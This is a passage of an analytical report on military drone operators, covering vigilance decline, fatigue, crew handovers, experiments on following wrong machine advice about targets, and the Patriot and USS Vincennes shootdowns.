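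In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), people supervised several unmanned vehicles on a long search-and-destroy mission with little to do. Their directed attention, meaning attention on the display and nothing else, declined from hour to hour. People who stayed more attentive to the display scored better, but Hart concluded that low workload did not necessarily lower performance.

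Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues give the figures behind that conclusion in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Hart's participants were distracted about 44% of the time and directed their full attention to the task for 34%. The best performer was distracted only 10% of the time. The second-best was distracted about 45% of the time but kept up by returning attention to the display at regular intervals.

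Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to induce that cycle with chimes. Nine MIT students each did two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. Each session had six targets to find and required about five minutes of work, or 2% of the time. The students could read, eat, use laptops and talk, yet they spent about 35 minutes working the controls and were distracted only 12% of the time. The chimes had no overall benefit, and some students found them confusing because they were already paying attention. One student, the most distracted, did follow the cycle and beat the average score in the sessions with chimes.

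Two groups doing much the same job were distracted 44% and 12% of the time. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had offered their students a prize for the best score, and they note that the students scored low on a test of proneness to boredom. A baseline for long watches therefore depends heavily on the operators and their incentives.

### Why performance declines

Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the rival accounts recommend different remedies.

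According to the resource account, associated with the psychologist Joel Warm, watching is hard work because it uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the supply refills. Sensitivity falls more on difficult tasks than on easy ones, as this account predicts. People also rate many vigilance tasks as demanding and frustrating. Gawron quotes Warm and two co-authors calling underload "a myth".

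According to the underload account, watchers have too little to do, so their arousal falls, their attention drifts to their phones or daydreams, and they are slow to refocus when something happens. Gawron lists older evidence that arousal matters: caffeine, nicotine, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock all reduce the decline in vigilance. But arousal cannot explain why vigilance declines more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, since the new operators seem keener and more alert.

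Expectation may explain why newcomers report fewer signals as a watch goes on. Trainees see many signals in a short time so that they learn what a signal looks like. On a real watch they find far fewer than they expect and gradually report less. Each unreported signal lowers their estimate of how common signals are, which makes them even more reluctant to report one. Gawron calls this the vicious circle hypothesis. Training with rarer signals reduced the decline.

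None of these accounts fully explains the drone simulation results. The resource account explains why the Florida students declined on the harder task and did worse with unreliable software, which gave them more to check. It does not easily explain their full recovery in the last 15 minutes, since a depleted supply should not return just because the task is about to end. Their workload ratings, 32 and 40 on a scale of 100, were also low for a task that supposedly exhausted them. On the first day of the Army study, performance declined at 4 events a minute but not at 19, which favors the underload account, since the resource account would predict the reverse. The Florida researchers suggest a mixture, in which light work slowly uses up attention while motivation also falls. That fits their data, but an account with two adjustable causes would fit many patterns.

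The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the laboratory display itself causes the decline in vigilance, by boring people and leaving them no control over what they do. If he is right, a better control station would prevent much of it.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

The Florida and Army researchers both measured percent correct, which cannot show whether a tired operator has lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion.

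In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) used signal detection theory to separate changes in sensitivity from changes in response bias. They had 56 people watch a stream of gray images and respond to those shown for 1.2 seconds but not to those shown for 0.8. Over time, sensitivity (d′) fell and the response criterion became stricter. Skinner and colleagues concluded that attention alone does not explain the decline.

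It is unclear from their numbers how separate the two changes are. For each step of time, d′ fell by 0.093 and the criterion rose by 0.052. If their criterion is the measure c from the first section, z(H) fell by about 0.10 and z(F) hardly moved, so people missed more targets while false alarms stayed level. Whatever the cause of that pattern, the formulas give a fall in d′ and a rise in c half as large as that fall. The two changes are hardest to distinguish when false alarms are already close to zero, because a stricter criterion then has almost no false alarms left to remove and the drop in hits looks like lost sensitivity.

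A stricter criterion may also be a correct adjustment. Signal detection theory has a formula for the best threshold, β, which is how many times likelier the evidence must be under "target" than under "non-target" before the observer should report:

best β = [share of non-targets ÷ share of targets] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If all four outcomes matter equally, the best β is 1 when half of all vehicles are military and 49 in the district where 20 of 1,000 are. An operator who trained on the half-and-half set and becomes more reluctant to call vehicles military over a long watch is therefore moving toward the best β for that district, unless misses are much worse than false alarms.

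The distinction matters when the operator is compared with a classifier. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the targets at any hour, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A fresh operator does better, finding 90% with the same false-alarm rate. Two hours later the operator finds 72%, so the classifier does better on hit rate alone. The table shows three ways the operator could have reached 72%. The last column gives the classifier's hit rate after testers set its threshold to match the operator's false-alarm rate, under the usual assumption of normal, equally wide distributions.

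| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Classifier's hit rate at the same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.18 | 80% |
| Two hours later, stricter criterion only | 72% | 1% | 2.9 | 0.88 | 56% |
| Two hours later, lower sensitivity only | 72% | 17% | 1.5 | 0.18 | 94% |
| Two hours later, looking away a fifth of the time | 72% | 4% | 2.3 | 0.58 | 77% |

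The operator who has only become stricter is still better than the classifier, and asking them to report doubtful cases would restore the 90%. The operator who has lost sensitivity is much worse than the classifier, and no instruction will help. The operator who looks away makes a fifth fewer hits and a fifth fewer false alarms, which changes both d′ and c even though their eyesight and standards are the same as before.

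Testers can distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a shift in the operator's criterion by collecting confidence ratings and drawing an ROC curve for each part of the watch. If only the criterion has shifted, the operator's performance moves to a new point on the same curve. To detect lapses of attention, testers can add a few targets so obvious that anyone looking at the screen would report them.

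### How far the laboratory results carry over

Some differences between real watches and these simulations should improve operators' performance, and others should worsen it. Professional crews have more training and more at stake than students. They drink coffee, while Kelley and colleagues made their soldiers go without it for 16 hours. They also talk to each other and to people outside the control station. But their watches last much longer than two hours, and far less happens in them. Kelley and colleagues believe that real event rates are often lower than even the rate in their slow condition.

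Low event rates also make real performance hard to measure. The MIT sessions had six targets in four hours, so an hour contained one or two, and a single miss changed that hour's hit rate by at least 50 percentage points. Researchers add targets to get usable numbers, but this removes the rarity that makes the real job hard. Their results are good evidence that performance can decline within an hour, but they don't reliably show how large the decline would be on an actual mission.

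The limited evidence from real crews is consistent with this. Tvaryanas (2006), in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, describes a study of Air Force crews flying the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor. Over an eight-hour shift, their reaction times rose by 7% to 18% and their attention lapsed more often, and 92% of them reported moderate to total boredom. A Predator pilot quoted by Mkrtchyan and colleagues described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake until someone walks out". The reaction-time test showed that crews became slower, but it did not measure how often they misclassified targets, for example by mistaking a truck for a launcher.

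### Fatigue from shifts and lost sleep

Both the vigilance decrement and ordinary fatigue affect an operator during an eight-hour shift. A change of task can relieve the decrement, but an operator can already be tired when the watch begins.

Tvaryanas cites an experiment in which people did as badly on a test of thinking and coordination after 17 hours awake as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. That level is above the 0.04% limit for US aircrew.

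An Army study in the same review shows the two problems combining. Drone crews flew missions of either three hours or eight to ten hours. On the long missions, they detected and recognized fewer targets at night and reacted more slowly. On the short missions, night made no difference. A baseline measured only on short night missions or long day missions would not have included this decline.

Surveys of Air Force drone crews have reported fatigue for two decades. In 2004 and 2005, researchers surveyed 172 Air Force shift workers and found more fatigue in a drone squadron than in a squadron with crewed aircraft. The Naval Postgraduate School surveyed Predator crews in December 2006, after a change to the shift schedule, and still found "a pervasive problem with chronic fatigue", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In another Air Force survey, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots described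 high operational stress. According to the magazine, the main causes are long hours, frequent shift changes, too few people and the strain of watching endless video.

The Air Force wanted enough pilots and sensor operators by 2024 to give crews breaks from combat operations. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2020 audit by the congressional watchdog, found that the service had missed its staffing goals and was not tracking progress towards the 2024 goal.

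The most recent reports are mostly about mental health. Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a review in *BMJ Military Health* of 14 studies of drone personnel in five countries. Between 25% and 37% of the personnel suffered severe emotional exhaustion, and the review lists long hours and broken sleep among the main factors. At a skills competition for drone crews in April 2026, a Reaper sensor operator said that round-the-clock operations "can be very draining on the psyche", according to EIN Presswire's *Reaper Smoke 2026 draws dozens of total and joint force RPA crews* (2026). Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone crews and of the analysts who examine their imagery. Military Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports that the study must assess shift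 work and sleep disruption, and is due by December 2026.

Exhaustion and stress are reasons to expect more errors, but these surveys do not measure errors, and there is no way to convert a 30% rate of emotional exhaustion into a hit rate. The Pentagon study would be much more useful for setting a baseline if it included a scored target test for crews at the start and end of day and night shifts.

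### Rotation and handover

The obvious remedy is to replace the operator. A Reaper can stay up for most of a day, so crews have to change anyway. One that crashed in August 2025 had been on a 19-hour mission, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*. With eight-hour shifts, a mission of that length needs three crews. (The length alone is no evidence that fatigue caused the crash.)

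Tvaryanas found that people on 12-hour shifts are more tired and perform worse than those on 8- or 10-hour shifts, and suggested handing over after 6 to 10 hours. Warm recommended keeping continuous monitoring under four hours. The Florida and Army results would support changing tasks even sooner, perhaps every half hour or hour.

Performance suffers after each handover because the new operator doesn't yet know the scene. Tvaryanas relies on evidence from air traffic control, the nearest job with good data. In a 1959 experiment, controllers performed markedly worse in their first five minutes after taking over. Letting them work in parallel beforehand, or listen and watch, removed about half of that loss. Later research found that controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes, and that nearly half came within the first 30. The second figure is hard to interpret without knowing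 how long controllers stayed at their posts, because if they usually worked for an hour, half the errors would fall in the first 30 minutes even at a constant error rate.

Drone accidents show a similar pattern. A disproportionate number of Predator mishaps from operator error happened early in the crew's duty period, and some aircraft were lost during handovers because the receiving control station had the wrong settings.

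If each new operator performs poorly for the first five minutes, rotating every 30 minutes means poor performance for a sixth of the watch. Rotating every two hours reduces this to a twenty-fourth, but gives vigilance time to decline. Overlapping the outgoing and incoming operators reduces the loss but requires more people, and the Air Force has been short of them. Army drone operators preferred longer turns because they felt they understood the tactical situation better.

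Continuity may matter even more when the target is a person. Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher who studies drone crews, told Military Times that some crews follow the same people for weeks, months or even years and learn their daily lives. An operator with that knowledge may recognize a visitor as a cousin who comes every Friday. A replacement without it may misidentify the visitor even when fully alert.

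Mission crews still hand over to one another, but handovers between the launch crew and the distant mission crew are becoming rarer. Newer Reapers can take off and land automatically under satellite control, as Nieberg explains in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (2026).

Other countermeasures have weaker support. Kelley and colleagues tried exposure to blue-green light and a second task, but the pandemic left two of their three groups with five people each, and the results were inconclusive. Gawron reports that it helps to tell operators how many signals they have missed, give them an accurate base rate and remind them periodically what a signal looks like. All three are hard to arrange on a real mission, where nobody knows for certain which targets are present. Supervisors could insert artificial targets, but irrelevant signals make people much slower to detect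 real ones. Even with a second watcher, vigilance can decline.

### What a baseline has to report about time on watch

In the Army's slow condition, the soldiers' accuracy was 92% in the first 15 minutes and 80% after the first half hour, and it averaged about 82% over two hours. A classifier with a steady 85% accuracy would do worse than the soldiers in a 15-minute test, but better in a test that covered the whole two hours or only the time after the first half hour.

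Testers should therefore report hit rates and false-alarm rates for each part of the watch, not just a single average, along with how often targets and other events appeared. They should also say whether the observers knew when the session would end, because the Florida students' performance recovered just before the end. To separate out the effects of fatigue, they need to record the time of day, how long each person had been awake, and how many shifts they had worked in a row. If the real watch includes handovers, the test should include them too, and the score should cover the new operator's first minutes.

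The classifier's hit rate can also change over a long flight, even though software does not get bored. Der and colleagues' detector did much worse over hot desert ground, and a drone that stays up from noon to midnight flies over ground that heats up and then cools. A fair comparison scores the operator and the classifier on the same hours of the same flight. If the operator is better in the first hour and the classifier in the third, the buyer can change the length of the watch before deciding whether to replace the operator.

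## Two experiments on following wrong advice about targets

A student in the Florida drone simulation who agreed with the software may have followed its advice or reached the same answer alone. Experimenters can tell these apart by asking for an answer before and after giving the advice. Changing a right answer to match wrong advice is a sign of automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice is a possible sign of algorithm aversion.

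Two research teams used this design on simulated military targets, with very different results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people usually changed their answers when a robot disagreed.

### Cadets, aircraft and a one-sentence adviser

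In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took a survey that lasted about 12 minutes. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by checking the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail against a guide.

The cadets practiced on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed ten scored rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each answer. In the first five, the features were partly obscured, but enough was visible to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and one feature could be completely hidden.

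After most answers, cadets received a recommendation of "friendly" or "enemy", attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". Cadets could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they got no advice and could not change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. The cadets never used a chatbot, although Defense One (2026) describes the resulting error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot".

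Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. Guessing between two answers scores 50% on average, so the average member of the public had barely learned the task. Someone who is guessing does no worse, on average, by following an adviser who is right half the time.

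Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

### What the percentages count

These percentages come only from the easier rounds with advice attributed to AI, which gave 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 trials and the public in 143. The advice was right in about half of these trials, so the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy, and background in and attitudes to AI. The estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

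Even those trials include people whose first answer was already wrong, and wrong advice matched that answer. The advice could mislead only people who were right at first. The last row of the table estimates how often it misled them, assuming that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| Trials in the denominator | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Public who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
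| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those with wrong advice (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

Cadets had more right answers that wrong advice could change, so accounting for this widens the gap between them and the public from a factor of about two to about three. The estimate is rough because the public may have improved after practice. If 65% of the public's first answers were right, their rate would be 28%.

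The rates for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person did not switch, which appears to include everyone whose first answer was already right. The cadets received right advice in about 258 trials, and 229 of these, or nearly nine in ten, count as rejections. If 77% of the first answers were right, the cadet already agreed with the adviser in about 199 of those 229 trials. In the other 30, the cadet refused a correction, out of 59 trials in which the first answer was wrong. The same calculation for the public gives about 304 refusals in 382 such trials.

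On these assumptions, cadets rejected valid corrections about half the time and the public about 80% of the time. The two groups would be equally averse only if the cadets lost most of their lead in accuracy once they were timed. The counting rule also largely explains why Kahn and colleagues found aversion far more common than automation bias in both groups. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

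Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the role of AI exposure. Cadets knew more about AI, but neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for attending West Point. The academy also selects its students, and they have a professional reason to take such a task seriously. The cadets made only 20 errors, so a few careless participants could change the rate noticeably. The model's 95% interval for the rate is 4.4% to 12.1%.

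Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the message called the adviser extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the wording, but the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so relying on the label did not make them more accurate.

### The nine-country survey

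The public sample came from a 2022 survey by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples represented only city dwellers. The average practice score across all 9,000 people was 2.65 out of 5, again close to what guessing would produce.

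People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often after advice from an AI than from a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer errors than an untrained person.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the predicted rate of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for people with a middling background in AI, measured by an index that combines knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, beginners distrust AI, people with some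 exposure trust it too much, and the best informed trust it about as much as they should.

The curve counts every switch, including justified switches to correct advice, so a peak of 25% could reflect automation bias, good judgment or both. The better evidence is that, among people who had done poorly during practice, the accuracy of switching decisions rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This fits the claim that informed people use advice better, although people with more AI background may also differ in other ways.

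People who were less skilled at the task also switched more often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

### A robot's random advice about a missile strike

Holbrook and colleagues told participants that they were directing an armed drone over 12 destinations, some occupied by enemies and some by civilians. At each destination, participants saw eight gray aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. A check mark over a picture meant enemies, and a tilde meant civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried, but did not have to recognize people or weapons.

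The participant answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire. The robot disagreed in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right. When it introduced itself, it had said that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was the participant's. To make the stakes feel real, Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

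They ran the experiment once in a laboratory, with 135 people from a university sample, and once online, with 423 US adults.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
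| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

"From about 70% to about 50%" is a fair rounding of the fall in accuracy in the laboratory but understates the fall online. The fall applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 trials, accuracy would have been about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reported that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the paper's figures are shares of decisions, not of people.

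The laboratory rates imply that when the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers more often if they had been wrong (about 72% of the time) than if they had been right (about 53%).

The online figures are less consistent with each other. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, a reversal rate of 67.3% would have left 44.8% of the final answers right. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right answers, which should make the figure higher than 44.8%, but they give 41.3%. Both can be true only if more than 75% of first answers were right in the trials with disagreement, well above the average of 65%. The online group clearly lost accuracy, but the exact size of the loss is doubtful.

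Whether this was overtrust depends on what participants could have known. In a choice between two answers, the best policy is to side with whoever is right more often, so someone who is right 72% of the time should yield only to an adviser who is right more often than that. Participants never learned who had been right. Afterwards, the online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Switching made sense for people who believed the robot was better, although that belief was mistaken.

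Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty. This is somewhat plausible, because the robot disagreed with the laboratory group in six of the 12 trials, while a perfect adviser would have disagreed in about three. But to notice the difference, participants would have needed a good idea of their own accuracy, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100.

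### Why the results differ

The robot experiments report reversals as a share of disagreements, while the headline figures for the cadets are shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the adviser agreed. The fairest comparison is how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice. By the estimates above, the cadets did so about 11% of the time, the public in the aircraft task about 35%, and the laboratory group about 53%.

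The public sample and the laboratory group were both young and had been to university. The gap between 35% and 53% is therefore probably due mainly to differences in the task and the adviser, and the gap between 11% and 35% is probably due mainly to differences in the people tested. The estimates are too rough to show which gap is larger.

The most important difference between the tasks is probably whether participants could check their answers. A cadet who received surprising advice in an easier round had just compared the aircraft with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol was gone, so participants could not look at it again. Those who deferred to the robot had started with an average confidence of about 49, compared with 66 for those who kept their original answer.

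Difficulty alone seems to matter less. In the nine-country survey, people switched only about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is weak evidence because many participants were close to guessing even during practice.

The practice also differed. Everyone in the aircraft task had five practice rounds with feedback, from which they could learn how good they were. Participants in the laboratory drone task had one practice round, in which the robot always agreed with them.

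Higher stakes did not make participants distrust the machine more overall. Those who saw pictures of children and bombed buildings deferred to it most often, although research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more serious. The stakes may have affected which judgments participants changed, since they were less willing to reverse a judgment of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

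A claim of extensive testing nearly doubled switching among the cadets, but most participants still followed the robot's advice even when it said it could be wrong. The robot's manner made little difference. Online, people reversed their answers 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid advised them and 65.1% when a plain machine gave its answer in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their results cannot show that people yield more to a machine than to a colleague. In the other experiment, the cadets treated human and machine advice almost alike. Much of what researchers call automation bias in these experiments may be the ordinary effect of hearing a second opinion.

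### Tests with other military personnel

The largest test on military personnel found that they preferred human sources. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the study in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026).

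In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which he and his colleagues found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this difference. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

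The effect of detail supports the idea that people resist a machine less when they can check its reasons. But a difference in approval rates is not enough to show algorithm aversion, because greater reluctance to approve the AI's recommendations would be good judgment if they were worse than the officers'.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot or hold fire. Each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger produced a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. An on-screen label, made to look like the output of recognition software, was right, wrong or absent.

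The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the 54 people in the first round. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 people. Again they found no significant effect. In a companion article, the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that people may sometimes give such labels no weight.

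That conclusion is plausible for clear video but weakly supported for the blurred round. In the statistical model for one set of blurred clips, participants correctly shot a uniformed man with a rifle an estimated 87% of the time with a wrong label and 70% with no label. With only 27 participants, even a difference that large was not statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

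The Australian results also provide an operator baseline, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues misread it. In the clear round, 77.6% of decisions were correct. They report that participants were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot, and infer that participants hesitated to shoot. Since half the clips showed a weapon, those two rates would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%. The figures are consistent with 77.6% only if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct.

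On that reading, the trainees shot about 94% of the people with weapons and 42% of those without. With blurred video, the figures were about 90% and 53%. The trainees were too ready to shoot, largely because they mistook an unusually shaped camera for a weapon. A classifier that recognized the camera could have corrected many of these errors if the trainees had paid attention to its labels.

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) reports a much smaller test in which 14 people, four of them active-duty soldiers, heard spoken orders from a human, a robot and a computer voice. Some of the orders were wrong. The soldiers and officer cadets waited for the full order before firing, while most of the other students ignored the orders. Everyone identified at least 98% of the targets correctly, so the test could barely measure the effect of bad advice.

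### Applying the rates to real operators

West Point cadets will become Army officers, but they are not sensor operators or image analysts. Experienced operators may resist wrong advice better because they know the imagery, or follow it more because they have seen the software succeed for months. The cadets also worked for only about 12 minutes, and rates from a short test may not hold for a long shift. In the Florida simulation, students agreed with the software less often as a two-hour watch went on.

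The three years between the surveys also weaken the comparison with the public. The outcome of interest is whether people follow an AI, and attitudes to AI may have changed between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, since identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' greater AI background to the spread of AI tools in those years. Testing a new public sample in the same month as the cadets would remove this weakness.

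Neither experiment measured errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, and the robot always gave an opinion. This is a serious gap for aided target recognition, where an operator who is good at rejecting false boxes may still miss vehicles the system did not box.

Participants also worked alone, whereas crews made the decisions in the accidents these researchers cite, which involved Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988. A second person may catch an error, but automation can make that less likely. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less before deciding.

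Finally, the advice in both studies was wrong far more often than a fielded system's should be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who gets wrong advice half the time and follows 8% of it makes four such errors in 100 decisions. If better software is wrong only 5% of the time but the reviewer follows 40% of its wrong advice, the total falls to two, although the reviewer is five times as likely to follow each piece of wrong advice.

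## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Two accidents cited by researchers on automation bias seem to show opposite errors. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, held data showing an airliner's normal climb. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes Patriot as biased towards the system and Aegis as biased towards the human, but the evidence supports the first description better than the second.

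### Patriot: friendly aircraft classified as missiles

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

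Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots also shot down a British and an American fighter in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot thought the battery was the enemy's and bombed its radar.

The Board's full report is classified, so the public account has gaps. The radar tracked both aircraft, and friend-or-foe equipment (IFF), which sends a radio query and waits for a coded reply, should have identified them as friendly. However, the Board found that the military IFF mode in use performed very poorly. The Patriot system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews had little information to check these classifications against, because a battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters,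 and even that was sometimes weak.

The Board does not say how many seconds the crews had. In a 2002 manual quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Army warned that time to decide about a ballistic missile was "very limited" and made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Training emphasized "rote drills", and the Board says operators learned to trust the software.

Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same four settings:

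| Setting | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Tracks the object | Labels it friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the object | Decides what to do about it |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out threats | Orders each engagement |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at objects that meet set criteria | Can halt an engagement |

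In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but that approval added no protection. SpaceNews's summary of the Board's findings, that Patriot had too much autonomy, is therefore incomplete.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts the blame earlier, on a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. This is compatible with automation bias, because bad software can explain why the label was wrong and automation bias can explain why nobody corrected it. But the two problems have different remedies. The Board wanted more operator involvement, which helps only if operators have information that the software lacks or has misread.

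The crews did have one such piece of information, the base rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles. Software that recognized all nine missiles and mislabeled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile would still have produced about four false labels, nearly a third of all its missile labels. A crew that knew this would have had reason to hesitate, but hesitating over a real missile could also have led to deaths.

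### Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai with 290 people on board. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

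| Time | Distance | What the tapes show | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas | Began tracking it |
| 06:50 | 40 | Climbing, sending a civil code | Announced an F-14 fighter and broadcast warnings |
| 06:51 | 28 | Climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Climbing through 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept warning |
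| 06:53 | 15–16 | Climbing | Began reporting a descent; the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 | Climbing through 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The F-14 label came from a separate IFF console, where an operator briefly saw Mode II 1100, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The console receives replies from a selected range, which the operator must adjust by hand as the aircraft approaches. He had set the range to cover Bandar Abbas, and atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Investigators considered this plausible but could not confirm it. The main system recorded only the airliner's civil code.

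The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to read it from small displays at their consoles. The petty officer who reported the descent had a display that would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack misperceives data that doesn't fit. The senior air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain without checking his own display. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

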